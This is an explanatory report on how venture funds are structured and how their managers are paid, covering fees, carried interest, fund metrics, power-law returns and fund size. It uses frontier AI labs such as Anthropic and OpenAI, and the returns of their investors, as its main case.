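# Venture fund economics and risk-taking in AI investment

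## How a venture fund works and how its managers are paid

Venture capital is money that professional investors use to buy shares in young private companies, which are usually too risky for a bank loan. The investors profit only if someone later pays more for the shares than they did. AI companies received about 65% of the value of US venture deals in 2025, according to iCapital, a firm that sells access to private funds. Some of this money goes to frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable general AI models. How venture investors are paid may therefore affect how fast these labs grow and what risks they take, although venture firms are only one of several kinds of backer.

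A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. It raises a fund, usually a limited partnership that lasts about ten years. The limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds and university endowments, supply the money. The general partner (GP), meaning the venture firm or one of its partners, runs the fund and chooses the investments. Metrick and Yasuda (2010) write in *Venture Capital and Other Private Equity* that GPs take an active part in the companies they buy into, often through board seats and veto rights, and that they need an exit, either a stock market listing or a sale of the company, to turn the stake into cash.

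### One fund from commitments to payout

If ten LPs each promise $10 million to a fund, its committed capital is $100 million. The LPs pay it in over several years, as the GP asks for it. If the GP starts investing in 2026, the fund belongs to the 2026 vintage, and investors will compare it with other funds that started that year and faced similar prices.

In this example, the GP charges a yearly management fee of 2% of the $100 million in committed capital, or $2 million, to pay for salaries and offices. According to Huether, Robinson and colleagues (2017), the standard terms are a fee of 2% to 2.5%, which often falls once the fund has finished investing, plus 20% to 25% of profits. If the fee stays at 2% for ten years, the GP has $80 million left to invest and puts $2 million into each of 40 companies.

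In one of them, the GP buys 2 million new shares at $1. The company now has 10 million shares, so its post-money valuation (the latest share price multiplied by all the shares) is $10 million. The fund owns 20%, which is roughly what a lead investor in an early round can often get, according to iCapital. Two years later, the company sells 2.5 million new shares to other investors at $8. Its post-money valuation is then 12.5 million times $8, or $100 million. The fund's share of the company falls to 16%, but its stake is recorded at $16 million. That is a markup of $14 million and a multiple of 8 on the original $2 million, although the fund has not yet received any cash from the investment.

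The same arithmetic applies at the largest scale. Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so investors who bought about 7% of the company set the recorded price of the whole company.

When a GP wants a larger stake in a company than the fund can sensibly hold, it can raise a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate pool of money for that one company. In the $8 round, an SPV might collect $15 million and buy three quarters of the new shares. An SPV usually has its own terms for fees and profit-sharing, and it holds no other companies whose losses could offset its gains.

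In year nine the company lists on the stock market at $75 a share. It has 16 million shares by then and is worth $1.2 billion, and the fund sells its 2 million shares for $150 million. The other 39 companies cost $78 million and bring in $50 million, so the fund collects $200 million in total. Lopsided results like these are normal in venture capital. The LPs first get back the $100 million they paid in, fees included. The other $100 million is profit, and the GP takes 20% of it, $20 million, as carried interest, or carry. The LPs end up with $180 million.

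Metrick and Yasuda stress that GPs earn carry only on realised gains, and only once the fund's total proceeds pass a threshold set in its contract. Most exits happen in the second half of a fund's life, so GPs can wait a long time for carry.

### Measuring a fund before it ends

LPs have to judge a fund long before the final payout, partly because the GP will ask them to invest in the next one. Suppose that after four years they have paid in $60 million, of which $52 million bought stakes in 26 companies and $8 million went to fees. One early sale has returned $6 million to them, and the GP estimates that their share of the unsold stakes is worth $84 million after carry.

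TVPI is the cash paid out plus the estimated value of what remains, divided by the money paid in. Here it is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. DPI counts only cash or shares that have reached the LPs, so it is 6 divided by 60, or 0.1. The two measures become equal only when the fund has sold everything, in this case at 1.8.

Unlike those two measures, the internal rate of return (IRR) takes account of time. It is the yearly growth rate implied by the size and timing of the cash flows, including an estimated value for whatever the fund still holds. An LP who pays in $100 and receives $180 five years later has earned 12.5% a year. If the $180 takes ten years to arrive, the IRR is 6.1%. A GP can therefore raise the IRR by selling sooner, even when the LPs receive no more money.

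The gap between funds' estimated value and the cash they have returned is currently wide. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) covers 2,775 funds, about 89% of them smaller than $100 million. Median TVPI rose in early 2026 for nearly every recent vintage, but median DPI for the 2019 and 2020 vintages was barely above zero. Fewer than a fifth of the 2017 and 2018 funds had returned as much cash as their LPs had paid in. For most vintages since 2017, the top tenth of funds had IRRs above 20%, while a fund at the 75th percentile had an IRR of 15.5% at most.

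### Why carry rewards spread-out outcomes

Carry gives the GP a share of the fund's profits but none of its losses. If a $100 million fund ends with $X million, carry is 20% of (X − 100) million dollars when X is above 100, and zero otherwise.

A $100 million fund with 20% carry might choose between two strategies. Leaving fees aside, the first returns $150 million for certain, so the profit is $50 million and the carry is $10 million. The second has a 10% chance of returning $1.5 billion and otherwise returns nothing. If it succeeds, the profit is $1.4 billion and the carry is $280 million, so the average carry is $28 million. On average, both strategies return $150 million, but the second pays the GP nearly three times as much carry.

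The GP's extra $18 million comes from the LPs, whose average payout falls from $140 million to $122 million. The GP gains this money only because it does not share the losses. If it had to pay 20% of any shortfall, it would owe $20 million in nine cases out of ten, or $18 million on average, which would cancel the gain.

Most funds spread their money across several companies. Suppose the GP splits the $100 million equally among 40 companies, each with an independent 10% chance of returning fifteen times its money. The average result is still $150 million, but gains on the winners must now cover losses on the others before any carry is due.

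| Strategy | Average proceeds | Average carry | Average left for LPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million for certain | $150m | $10m | $140m |
| 40 independent bets | $150m | $11.8m | $138.2m |
| One bet with a 10% chance | $150m | $28m | $122m |

Risky companies alone raise the GP's average pay only slightly. The increase is large when the fund concentrates its money in a few companies, or when its companies succeed and fail together, as those in an all-AI portfolio might.

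### What holds managers back

LPs usually require the managers to invest their own money in the fund. Bienz, Thorburn and Walz (2020), in *Ownership, wealth, and risk-taking*, cite an average stake of 2.4% and a median of 1% for US buyout funds, which buy control of established companies, often with borrowed money. A 1% stake of $1 million would grow to $1.5 million on average under any of the three strategies. It would therefore not change the ranking in the table, and would affect the managers' choice of strategy only if they were afraid of losing the money.

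Bienz and colleagues model how managers' fear of losing their own money affects the risk they take. Part of the risk a manager chooses is proportional to the carry rate divided by the manager's own share of the fund. With 20% carry and a 1% share, the ratio is 20, and with a 5% share it drops to 4. The model also assumes that people grow less averse to risk as they get richer. To test this, they used Norway's public tax records to find the wealth of the managers behind 62 buyouts. Managers chose safer companies when they had more at stake, but almost only when the stake was large relative to their wealth. Its size in dollars, or as a percentage of the fund, predicted little. These buyout managers had typically put about half their taxable wealth into their funds. A venture partner already rich from earlier funds has much less to fear from losing a 1% share.

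The need to raise another fund also restrains GPs from taking risks. A second $100 million fund would bring in $20 million in fees over ten years. If LPs refused to back a GP who had lost everything, the gamble in the example would cost the GP an average of $18 million in fees, exactly what it adds in carry. But this calculation omits the one-in-ten chance that the GP multiplies the fund fifteenfold and can then raise far more than $100 million for the next one.

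Chung, Sensoy and colleagues (2010), in *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows*, estimated how much future fundraising is worth to a GP. For an average first-time venture fund, each extra dollar returned to LPs brings the GP 25 cents in carry and roughly another 11 to 13 cents in expected income from later funds. The expected income from later funds shrinks as a firm builds a record. Assuming up to five further funds, it falls from 61% of the carry for a first fund to 18% for a third. A single bad fund should therefore matter least to the venture firms with the longest records, which also have the easiest access to the frontier labs. Fundraising can also make firms less patient. Chung and colleagues cite the economist Paul Gompers, who found that young venture firms tend to take companies public too early to impress investors.

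Reputation may be a weaker check in venture capital than elsewhere. In their model, Bienz and colleagues assume, but do not test, that LPs blame a manager more when a safe company fails than when a risky one does. If they are right, failures that everyone expected do little harm to a venture investor's reputation.

### Harm to people outside the fund

All of these restraints concern losses to the fund. Harm to anyone else affects the GP's pay only when it lowers the company's share price through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

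Suppose the $1.2 billion company in the example has a product that does $3 billion of damage to strangers. If no court or regulator acts and customers stay, the fund still sells its stake for $150 million and the carry is still $20 million. If a regulator fines the company $120 million and its value drops by the same amount, the fund's stake falls by $15 million and the GP's carry by $3 million. If a court orders the company to pay for all the damage, its shareholders lose their whole investment, the carry falls to zero, and the victims still bear $1.8 billion because the company has no money left.

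The loss stops there because shareholders do not ordinarily owe a company's debts. Under the Delaware statute that Counsel Stack reproduces, the LPs are also not liable for the fund's own obligations unless they are general partners too or take part in controlling the business. Washington, D.C., protects even limited partners who take part in control, according to the D.C. Council's *No liability as limited partner for limited partnership obligations*. General partners are personally liable for what the partnership owes, but venture firms usually set up the GP as a limited-liability company, which shields the individuals behind it.

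Every shareholder has limited liability, so capped losses and uncapped gains are not unique to venture capital. Carry, the manager's share of the fund's profits, adds to this imbalance because the person choosing the investments shares fully in the best outcomes but very little in the worst.

### The other backers of AI labs

The incentives described so far apply to funds with outside investors, a fixed life and carry, but much of the frontier labs' money comes from other sources.

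OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of that, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left about a tenth of the round for everyone else, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Venture firms had a bigger part in Anthropic's May round, which Sequoia Capital led with three other investment firms. After Anthropic listed in November, two of its main venture backers together held shares worth about $50 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Amazon and Google together held far more, about $308 billion at the listing price, based on figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

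Cloud companies have no LPs to repay and don't need an exit. Metrick and Yasuda note that corporate investors care more about how an investment fits their existing business, and Anthropic fits Google's and Amazon's closely. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the computing power. The two companies also keep a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their clouds. They therefore gain from Anthropic's growth even if its shares don't rise in value, though they also sell rival models. Their shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so any influence they have comes from supply contracts.

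Sovereign funds invest a state's money and can hold for decades. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will keep its stake after the listing. A GP with a ten-year fund cannot promise to do the same. Fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which joined the May round, mainly serve savers in the public markets. Mutual funds like theirs generally charge a flat percentage of assets, with no carry, and let savers withdraw on demand.

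An investor without carry or a closing date can still press a lab to hurry. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on the lab going public or reaching a technological milestone.

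## How one stake in Anthropic can pay for a whole fund

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering for $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the public offering, for roughly $2 billion, and the rest were new shares. The venture firms that had backed Anthropic therefore still held very large stakes after the offering but had received very little cash from it.

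The size of those stakes depends on which shares one counts. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026). The fully diluted value, which also counts shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options, was $1.8 trillion. At the listing price of $83, the two values were about $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

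Reports can also disagree about the size of an investor's stake because they use different share counts. Lightspeed Venture Partners owns over 2% of Anthropic according to one account and 1.8% according to another. Dina puts Lightspeed's stake at about $25 billion at the listing price, or roughly 300 million shares. That is 2.2% of the existing shares and 1.7% of the fully diluted count, so both accounts may describe the same holding.

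### What the venture firms paid and what they hold

The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more. Most of the detailed estimates also come from The Information, as cited in 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day before the listing. These estimates multiply each firm's percentage by an expected valuation of $1.4 trillion and do not fully account for the new shares Anthropic was about to sell.

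| Firm | Money put in | Value of stake | Basis of the value | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | about $1bn | about $21bn | expected $1.4tn valuation | 21 |
| Spark Capital | $777m | about $14bn | expected $1.4tn valuation | 18 |
| Notable Capital | about 10% of the US part of one fund | 1.5 times the US part of that fund | reported paper return after the listing | 15 |
| Lightspeed | over $3bn | over $25bn | expected $1.4tn valuation | 8 |
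| Iconiq | $6.1bn | about $28bn | expected $1.4tn valuation | 4.5 |

These values are approximate. Dina values Menlo's stake at $25 billion at the listing price, rather than $21 billion. A stake worth $25 billion at $83 a share was worth $29 billion after the first day and $27 billion a day later, when the price dropped to $88.91. John (2026) reports in *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* that Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, expects the shares to stay volatile.

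Spark led Anthropic's $450 million round in May 2023, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. It invested $75 million then and about $700 million over five later rounds. Anthropic's valuation rose more than 300-fold between the May 2023 round and the listing, but Spark made only 18 times its money because it invested nine tenths of it later, at higher prices, and Anthropic kept issuing new shares.

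Firms that invested later earned lower multiples, though some gained more in dollars. Iconiq co-led a round in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Its multiple is a quarter of Spark's, but its paper gain is $22 billion, compared with Spark's $13 billion. Coatue, which helped lead a round at $380 billion in February 2026, has roughly doubled its $4.75 billion investment.

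### The stake against the fund

Notable is primarily an early-stage investor, and Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025 was by far the highest it had accepted in 25 years. Many of its LPs were perplexed, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). Notable invested about a tenth of the US part of a fund of more than $1 billion. At 15 times the amount invested, the stake is now worth about one and a half times the whole US part of the fund. Selling at that price would give the LPs a profit even if every other American company in the fund failed.

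Menlo wanted more of Anthropic than its existing fund could hold, so it raised $750 million from its LPs through an SPV. That was about three quarters of the money it invested in Anthropic. If every dollar earned the same return, the SPV's part of the stake is worth almost $16 billion and the rest about $5 billion. In June 2026 Menlo raised $3 billion for new funds, the most in the firm's 50 years (Dina, 2026, *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund*). On this estimate, even the smaller part of the stake is worth more than Menlo has ever raised at one time.

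At the usual rate of 20%, the GP's carry on Menlo's $20 billion profit would be $4 billion, although the SPV may have other terms. Most of the profit goes to the LPs. Dina reports that Menlo's Matt Murphy told CNBC the firm had delivered returns of more than $1 billion each to more than five of its investors.

Sound Ventures, a firm founded by the talent manager Guy Oseary and the actor Ashton Kutcher, shows the same effect at a smaller scale. It launched a $240 million AI fund in the spring of 2023 and bought its first $35 million of Anthropic that year. John puts its total investment in Anthropic at about $435 million and the stake at $7 billion, about 16 times that amount, again at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If the AI fund made the first purchase, that purchase alone should be worth at least $560 million, more than twice the size of the fund. It is probably worth more, since Sound paid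 its lowest price in that round.

The totals for Spark, Lightspeed and Iconiq cover each whole firm. 金融界 notes that SPVs and other funds hold some of the venture firms' shares. A fund that bought Anthropic in 2023 would have very different returns from a newer fund at the same firm that bought in 2026, so the firm's overall multiple is a poor estimate of either fund's return.

### How venture returns are distributed

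Anthropic is an extreme example of a pattern investors have long known. Most venture investments lose money, and a very few produce most of the total return. Statisticians call this kind of distribution a power law.

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023), written by staff at the venture firm Moonfire Ventures, draws on several sets of investment records. Correlation Ventures, another venture firm, examined more than 21,000 investments from 2004 to 2013 and more than 27,000 from 2009 to 2018. AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups, examined 1,808 investments made through its site. Horsley Bridge, an LP in several US venture funds, examined 7,000 investments from 1975 to 2014. The two Correlation samples overlap by five years, and Horsley Bridge could count only investments by funds it had chosen to back. None of these is a random sample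 of start-ups.

Farina and colleagues find that a simple curve fits the broad pattern well. It has a minimum return of 0.35 times the money and an exponent of 2.05. The exponent belongs to the curve's density, which gives the relative likelihood of each multiple x:

f(x) = (1.05 / 0.35) × (x / 0.35)^−2.05

Adding up the density above a given multiple lowers the exponent by one. The chance that an investment returns more than x times the money is therefore

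P(multiple > x) = (0.35 / x)^1.05

The exponent in the second formula is 1.05. Using the other exponent, 2.05, by mistake would imply that only one investment in a thousand returns ten times its cost and that the average investment loses about a third of its money. With 1.05, the chances are as follows.

| Return on the investment | Chance |
|---|---|
| More than the money put in | 33% |
| More than 10 times | 3% |
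| More than 100 times | 0.26% |
| More than 1,000 times | 0.02% |

The median return is 0.35 × 2^(1/1.05), or about 0.7 times the money invested, so a typical investment loses about a third of its value. The mean return is much higher, at 0.35 × 1.05 / 0.05, or 7.35 times the money invested.

No fund should expect to earn 7.35 times its money, however. The formula allows returns of any size, and more than half of that mean comes from multiples above 20,000, the estimated return on the first angel investment in Google. Farina and colleagues note that the highest returns in recent years have ranged from 50 times to more than 1,000 times. The mean drops to 2.6 if returns are capped at 1,000 times the investment, to 2.1 with a cap of 100, and to 1.9 with a cap of 50. The mean is also very sensitive to the exponent. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, the exponent is 2.3 and the mean without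 a cap is only 1.5.

The curve also understates losses, because its lowest possible return is 35% of the money invested. On AngelList, investments that lost money lost 81% on average. Farina and colleagues correct for this by stretching the lower part of the curve down to zero, which reduces the median to about 0.5.

The curve covers only early investments. Farina and colleagues say later ones carry less risk and less upside, so the 3% chance of a tenfold return does not apply to Iconiq's investment in a company already worth $183 billion.

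### The cost of missing a winner

The $100 million fund in the previous section put $2 million into each of 40 companies. One returned $150 million and the other 39 together returned $50 million. Suppose the GP had turned down the best company and put the $2 million into one that failed. The fund would have collected $50 million instead of $200 million, the LPs would have lost half their money, and the GP would have earned no carry instead of $20 million.

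Missing the winner costs the GP 50 times as much as backing another company that fails. If one more of the other companies had failed and lost the fund $2 million, the carry would have dropped by $400,000.

This affects which companies a GP wants to back. A $2 million investment in a company with a 90% chance of returning 1.5 times the money, and otherwise nothing, returns $2.7 million on average. The same investment in a company with a 2% chance of returning 75 times the money returns $3 million on average. The second is the better investment even though it fails 49 times out of 50. A GP who thinks this way will ask how big a company could become before asking how likely it is to fail, and may reject a sound business because its market is too small.

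Even a fund that follows this logic can easily miss the big winners. If each investment has a 3% chance of returning ten times its cost, about 30% of funds with 40 companies would have no such investment. GPs have good reason to fear missing a company like Anthropic. Sequoia passed on it at lower prices, then first invested in early 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

### Whether small funds need giants

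On Farina and colleagues' curve, a small fund can do well from companies that exit at moderate values, but a fund of any size needs some investments that return at least ten times their cost. Without the top 3% of investments, the average return is about 1.2 times the money invested. A $100 million fund that invests $80 million after fees would then collect about $94 million and lose money. If the top 3% are included, but with no return above 50 times, it would collect about $151 million.

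A small fund can get those multiples from much smaller companies. In the earlier example, the fund owned 12.5% of its best company at the exit. With that share, a company worth $800 million would pay back a $100 million fund. A $1 billion fund would need a company worth $8 billion, and a $10 million fund would need one worth $80 million. The smallest fund would have to invest very early, though, when $200,000 still buys a fifth of a company.

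Farina and colleagues also simulated 100,000 funds for each of many portfolio sizes. Even when no investment could return more than 50 times its cost, the chance of doubling the fund rose with the number of companies up to 40, then fell. A modest fund can therefore succeed without an investment like Anthropic. Investors search for companies that might become enormous mainly when their funds and investments are large. To make ten times its money on Anthropic, Iconiq would need a stake worth $61 billion.

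### Whether investors can pick the winners

The argument so far assumes that a GP can recognise a possible winner. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) tested this by comparing 8,249 investors with random selection. Their data cover 26,522 start-ups, though some may be counted more than once because the total adds up three funding stages. For each investor, they replaced every company with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times.

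The real portfolios looked very much like the random ones. Investors were no more likely than random pickers to achieve high multiples, and the best investors did no better than the luckiest of an equal number of random pickers would have. Investors were slightly better at avoiding total failure. About 18% of real portfolios contained no company that raised another round, roughly two percentage points fewer than under random selection.

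These results depend on an unusual measure of success. Knicker and colleagues did not have company valuations, so they divided the amount a start-up raised in its next round by the amount it raised in the current one. This ratio matches the rise in valuation only if the company sells the same share of itself in both rounds. The researchers also gave a score of zero to any company that raised nothing within three years, so a profitable company that needed no more money counts as a failure.

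The measure also covers only one step. The study ends at Series C, the third lettered round, but Anthropic's later rounds show what the measure leaves out. The company raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 and $13 billion that September, so anyone who invested in March would score 3.7. Notable invested in the March round and now has about 15 times its money. The gains that matter most to a fund build up over many rounds, and a study of single steps cannot show whether some investors are better at finding them.

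The random portfolios also consist only of companies that some investor had already chosen to fund, so the study can test whether investors differ from one another, but not whether they choose better than someone picking from all the start-ups that ask for money. Knicker and colleagues add that their method ignores differences in access and reputation, which may decide who can invest in the best companies. They also count every investment equally, whereas Notable's return came partly from putting a tenth of its US money into one company. They cite earlier work by the economists Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar, which found that some private equity firms perform well repeatedly. This suggests some skill.

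The study still gives good reason to doubt that one big success proves a GP's judgment. Among thousands of investors, a few would own a stake in the next Anthropic by luck.

A GP with no special skill is safest spreading the fund's money widely. In simulations by Farina and colleagues, where funds picked companies at random, none of the 100,000 funds that held 100 companies each got back less than 55% of its money. Anthropic's venture backers instead put large sums into a single company. They may have had good evidence. Notable, for example, had seen developers choose Anthropic's model Claude over ChatGPT about 70% of the time. But a GP also earns more carry on average from a concentrated bet, with or without skill, as the example of the single 10% chance showed.

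### What tolerance of failure pays for

Defenders of venture capital argue that it finances inventions that banks refuse, and the arithmetic supports them. A bank that lends $2 million for a year at 10% interest earns at most $200,000. If failed borrowers pay back nothing, ten out of eleven borrowers must repay in full for the bank to break even. On Farina and colleagues' curve, two thirds of early investments return less than they cost. No normal interest rate could make up for that many losses, but a shareholder can accept them because the gains from a success have no upper limit.

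In 2023, Anthropic was a poor candidate for a bank loan because it had little revenue, despite having raised about $1.1 billion. When the venture firm Bessemer considered investing in April 2024, its partners warned in a memo that they could lose some or all of the money, according to Dina. By October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, VCCircle reports. Investors who had insisted on a low chance of failure would have missed that growth.

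However, venture funds deserve only part of the credit. Most showed little interest in Anthropic during its first two years, according to 金融界. The early money came mainly from cloud companies and wealthy individuals, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021, two years before Spark's investment. These individuals also accepted a high chance of failure, and they did not need carry as an incentive because they were investing their own money.

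A willingness to lose money is also different from a willingness to sell unsafe products. A company developing a new kind of battery may have a 95% chance of failure and pose no danger to anyone outside it. The search for enormous winners encourages unsafe products only if caution reduces the company's chance of becoming enormous, perhaps because a rival would get there first, and the cost of any harm falls mostly on people other than the shareholders. Neither condition follows from the distribution of returns, so the evidence has to come from what companies and their investors did, including Anthropic's safety decisions.

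An investor also has more to lose once a company succeeds. A fund that puts $2 million into a new start-up can lose no more than $2 million if the product is a disaster. Menlo now holds about $25 billion of Anthropic. A scandal that cut the share price by 10% would cost Menlo and its LPs about $2.5 billion, and at a 20% carry rate the GP would lose about $500 million in carry. A venture firm in that position has a strong reason to want the lab to avoid accidents that would lower its share price.

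## Fees and fund size at Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures

Carry depends on a fund's profit, but the management fee depends mainly on its size. A GP can therefore earn more by raising a larger fund, even if it performs worse. In 2026, two venture firms with stakes in frontier labs raised more than twice as much as they had a few years earlier.

In January, Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, announced just over $15 billion for new funds. An earlier set of five funds had raised $7.2 billion, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the firm's lawyers. Almost half of the new money, $6.75 billion, is for a growth fund, which invests in larger, more established start-ups. In June, Menlo Ventures announced $3 billion for two funds, one for very young companies and one for growth, according to its *Menlo Turns 50 and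 Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). It had raised $1.35 billion in November 2023, according to Cooley's *Menlo Ventures Announces $1.35 Billion in New Capital* (2023).

Most of their competitors were struggling to raise money. US venture firms raised $66.1 billion in 2025, down from $101.3 billion in 2024 and nearly $223 billion in 2022, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). Axios attributes the decline mainly to LPs wanting cash back from old funds before they paid into new ones. A growing share of the money goes to the largest funds. In roughly the first half of 2026, funds of more than $1 billion took almost 72% of the total and first-time managers took less than 10%, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook cited in Garfinkle's *As mega-funds grab 72% of all capital raised* (2026). Even among the mostly small funds that Carta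 tracks, those with at least $100 million took 57% of the money raised in 2025, up from 31% eight years earlier.

### Pay at a small fund and a large one

Suppose two funds each charge 2% of committed capital for five years and 1% for the next five, so fees total 15% of commitments. Both take 20% of profits. The first fund raises $100 million and triples it. The second raises $5 billion and returns 1.5 times that amount.

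| | $100 million fund | $5 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| Total proceeds | $300m | $7.5bn |
| Fees over ten years | $15m | $750m |
| Carry | $40m | $500m |
| Managers' total pay | $55m | $1.25bn |
| Fees as a share of pay | 27% | 60% |
| LPs' payout per dollar paid in | $2.60 | $1.40 |

The large fund does much worse for its LPs but pays its managers 23 times as much. If it only gave the LPs their money back, its managers would still earn $750 million. The $100 million fund would have to return about 38 times its money to pay its managers that much.

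The large fund needs more people and has to pay them from its fees, but a $50 million investment does not take 50 times as much work as a $1 million one. If the $5 billion fund employed ten times as many people as the small fund, it would still collect five times as much in fees per employee.

The managers' own money does little to offset this. In funds of $1 million to $10 million, the median GP contributes 2% of the total, and managers of the largest funds typically contribute a smaller share, according to Carta's *Five ways that fund economics differ between large and small VC funds*. A 1% stake in the $5 billion fund would cost $50 million, half the managers' first-year fees.

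On the same terms, Andreessen Horowitz's new funds would bring in $300 million a year in fees at first and $2.25 billion over ten years. Menlo's would bring in $60 million a year at first and $450 million over ten years. The real figures depend on contracts that venture firms rarely publish. Older funds also keep paying fees. Fortune estimated Andreessen Horowitz's fee income at about $500 million a year, based on more than $35 billion raised over seven years. That is about 1.4% of the money raised, a plausible average if some of the older funds had moved to a lower rate.

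### Lower rates and fees on invested money

Large funds can charge lower fee rates, but only a very large cut would cancel the effect of size. If the $5 billion fund charged half as much, its managers would earn $375 million in fees and $875 million in total, still 16 times the pay at the small fund. The large fund's rate would have to fall to about 0.1% of commitments a year before its fees alone matched the small fund's total pay, including carry.

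A higher carry rate would tie pay more closely to results. Kaplan and Schoar (2005) note in *Private Equity Performance* that some of the most successful venture firms have raised their share of profits to 25% or 30%. At 30%, the large fund's carry would be $750 million, equal to its fees.

LPs can also insist on paying fees only on money the fund has invested. Suppose the $5 billion fund charges 2% a year on the cost of the stakes it still holds. If it invests evenly over five years and sells evenly over the next five, fees total about $450 million instead of $750 million. If it invests everything at once and sells nothing for ten years, fees total about $830 million. This removes the GP's incentive to raise money the fund doesn't need, but gives it an incentive to invest quickly and sell slowly.

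In 2016 Andreessen Horowitz raised $1 billion for its main fund and $500 million for a parallel fund that charged fees only once it had committed the money to investments, according to Fortune (2016). Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, called the second fund "basically a standby" for good later-stage opportunities and said the firm did not have to invest all of it. Ordinary fees totaling 15% of that $500 million would have cost the limited partners $75 million, whether or not the firm invested the money.

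### How much of managers' pay is fixed

Metrick and Yasuda (2010), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, estimated that about two thirds of fund managers' expected revenue came from payments that did not depend on performance. They modeled this revenue using contract terms they obtained from a large investor for 238 funds raised between 1993 and 2006. The sample combines venture and buyout funds, which differed sharply, so the figure is not an estimate for venture capital alone.

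Fees make up only 27% of pay at the $100 million fund in the table because that fund tripled its money. If only one such fund in four does that and the rest earn no carry, carry averages $10 million per fund and fees make up 60% of average pay.

Carry rewards GPs for backing long shots, but fees can make them more cautious. A GP who cares mostly about fees wants to raise a large fund, invest it and avoid a result bad enough to scare off LPs. Such a GP might prefer a well-known lab to an obscure start-up, because LPs are less likely to blame a manager for a loss that many respected investors shared.

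### Whether larger funds earn less

The evidence on whether larger funds perform as well as smaller ones is mixed. If they did, LPs would have less reason to worry about fund growth. Part of the difficulty is that good managers find it easier to raise large funds, so comparing funds by size also means comparing different managers.

Kaplan and Schoar studied 746 funds, mostly started before 1995, of which 577 were venture funds. They measured each fund's public market equivalent (PME), which compares what LPs received with what they would have earned by putting the same money in the stock market at the same times. A PME above 1 means the fund beat the market. Larger funds generally had higher PMEs, but performance declined among the very largest. When a firm raised a larger fund than before, returns tended to fall. Kaplan and Schoar estimate that doubling a fund's size lowers its PME by about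 0.1. The effect is similar but less certain for venture funds alone, which averaged only $103 million in 1990 dollars.

*Scale, Scope, and Speed in Private Capital Funds* (Brown, Fermand and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample of 10,276 private funds of all kinds. The smallest quarter of venture funds had an average PME of 1.87, compared with 1.50 for the largest quarter, mainly because of a few small funds with very high returns. Across all fund types, the median large fund did about as well as the median small one. Growth from one fund to the next had no clear relationship with returns, which conflicts with Kaplan and Schoar's finding. Neither study provides much evidence about a $6.75 billion growth fund, and more than 80% of the funds in the newer sample had less than $1 billion.

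More recent comparisons also find the highest multiples among small funds. Walker (2025), in *Small VC Funds Outperform Larger Ones After 8 Years*, reports that the top tenth of Carta's funds with $1 million to $10 million had higher TVPIs than the top tenth in any other size group. Santé Ventures, a small venture firm, found that funds under $350 million were 50% more likely to return 2.5 times their money than funds over $750 million, according to Axios' *Smaller venture funds continue to outperform the largest ones* (2023). Santé used public data, but Institutional Investor points out that the firm has an interest in that conclusion.

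Bhardwaj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Does Fund Size Affect Private Equity Performance?*, tried to separate the effect of fund size from the manager's skill. They used large gifts to universities, which invest some of the money with managers they already back, so those managers' funds grow for a reason unrelated to skill. A 1% increase in size lowered the yearly return to LPs by 0.1 percentage points, because larger funds made larger deals and those deals did worse. The study covers private equity in general, and the extra deals involved more borrowing, so the effect in venture capital could differ.

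If the estimate did apply, it would show why LPs and managers can disagree about growth. Suppose a $100 million fund earns its LPs 15% a year for five years, giving them a profit of $101 million. A $110 million fund would earn 14% a year, so the LPs would invest another $10 million and make almost the same profit, about $102 million. Carry would hardly change, but the managers' fees would rise by 10%.

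LPs have their own reasons to accept large funds. A pension fund that manages hundreds of billions of dollars gains little from a tiny investment, however high its multiple, and each investment takes time to check, as Carta's *In recent vintages, $1M-$10M VC funds tend to outperform $100M+ funds* points out. Brown and colleagues add that large funds give more consistent returns, which suits an LP that cannot pick the best small funds. A fund manager writing in Fast Company argues that venture firms' real customers are LPs rather than founders, and that the firms grow to attract the LPs with the most money.

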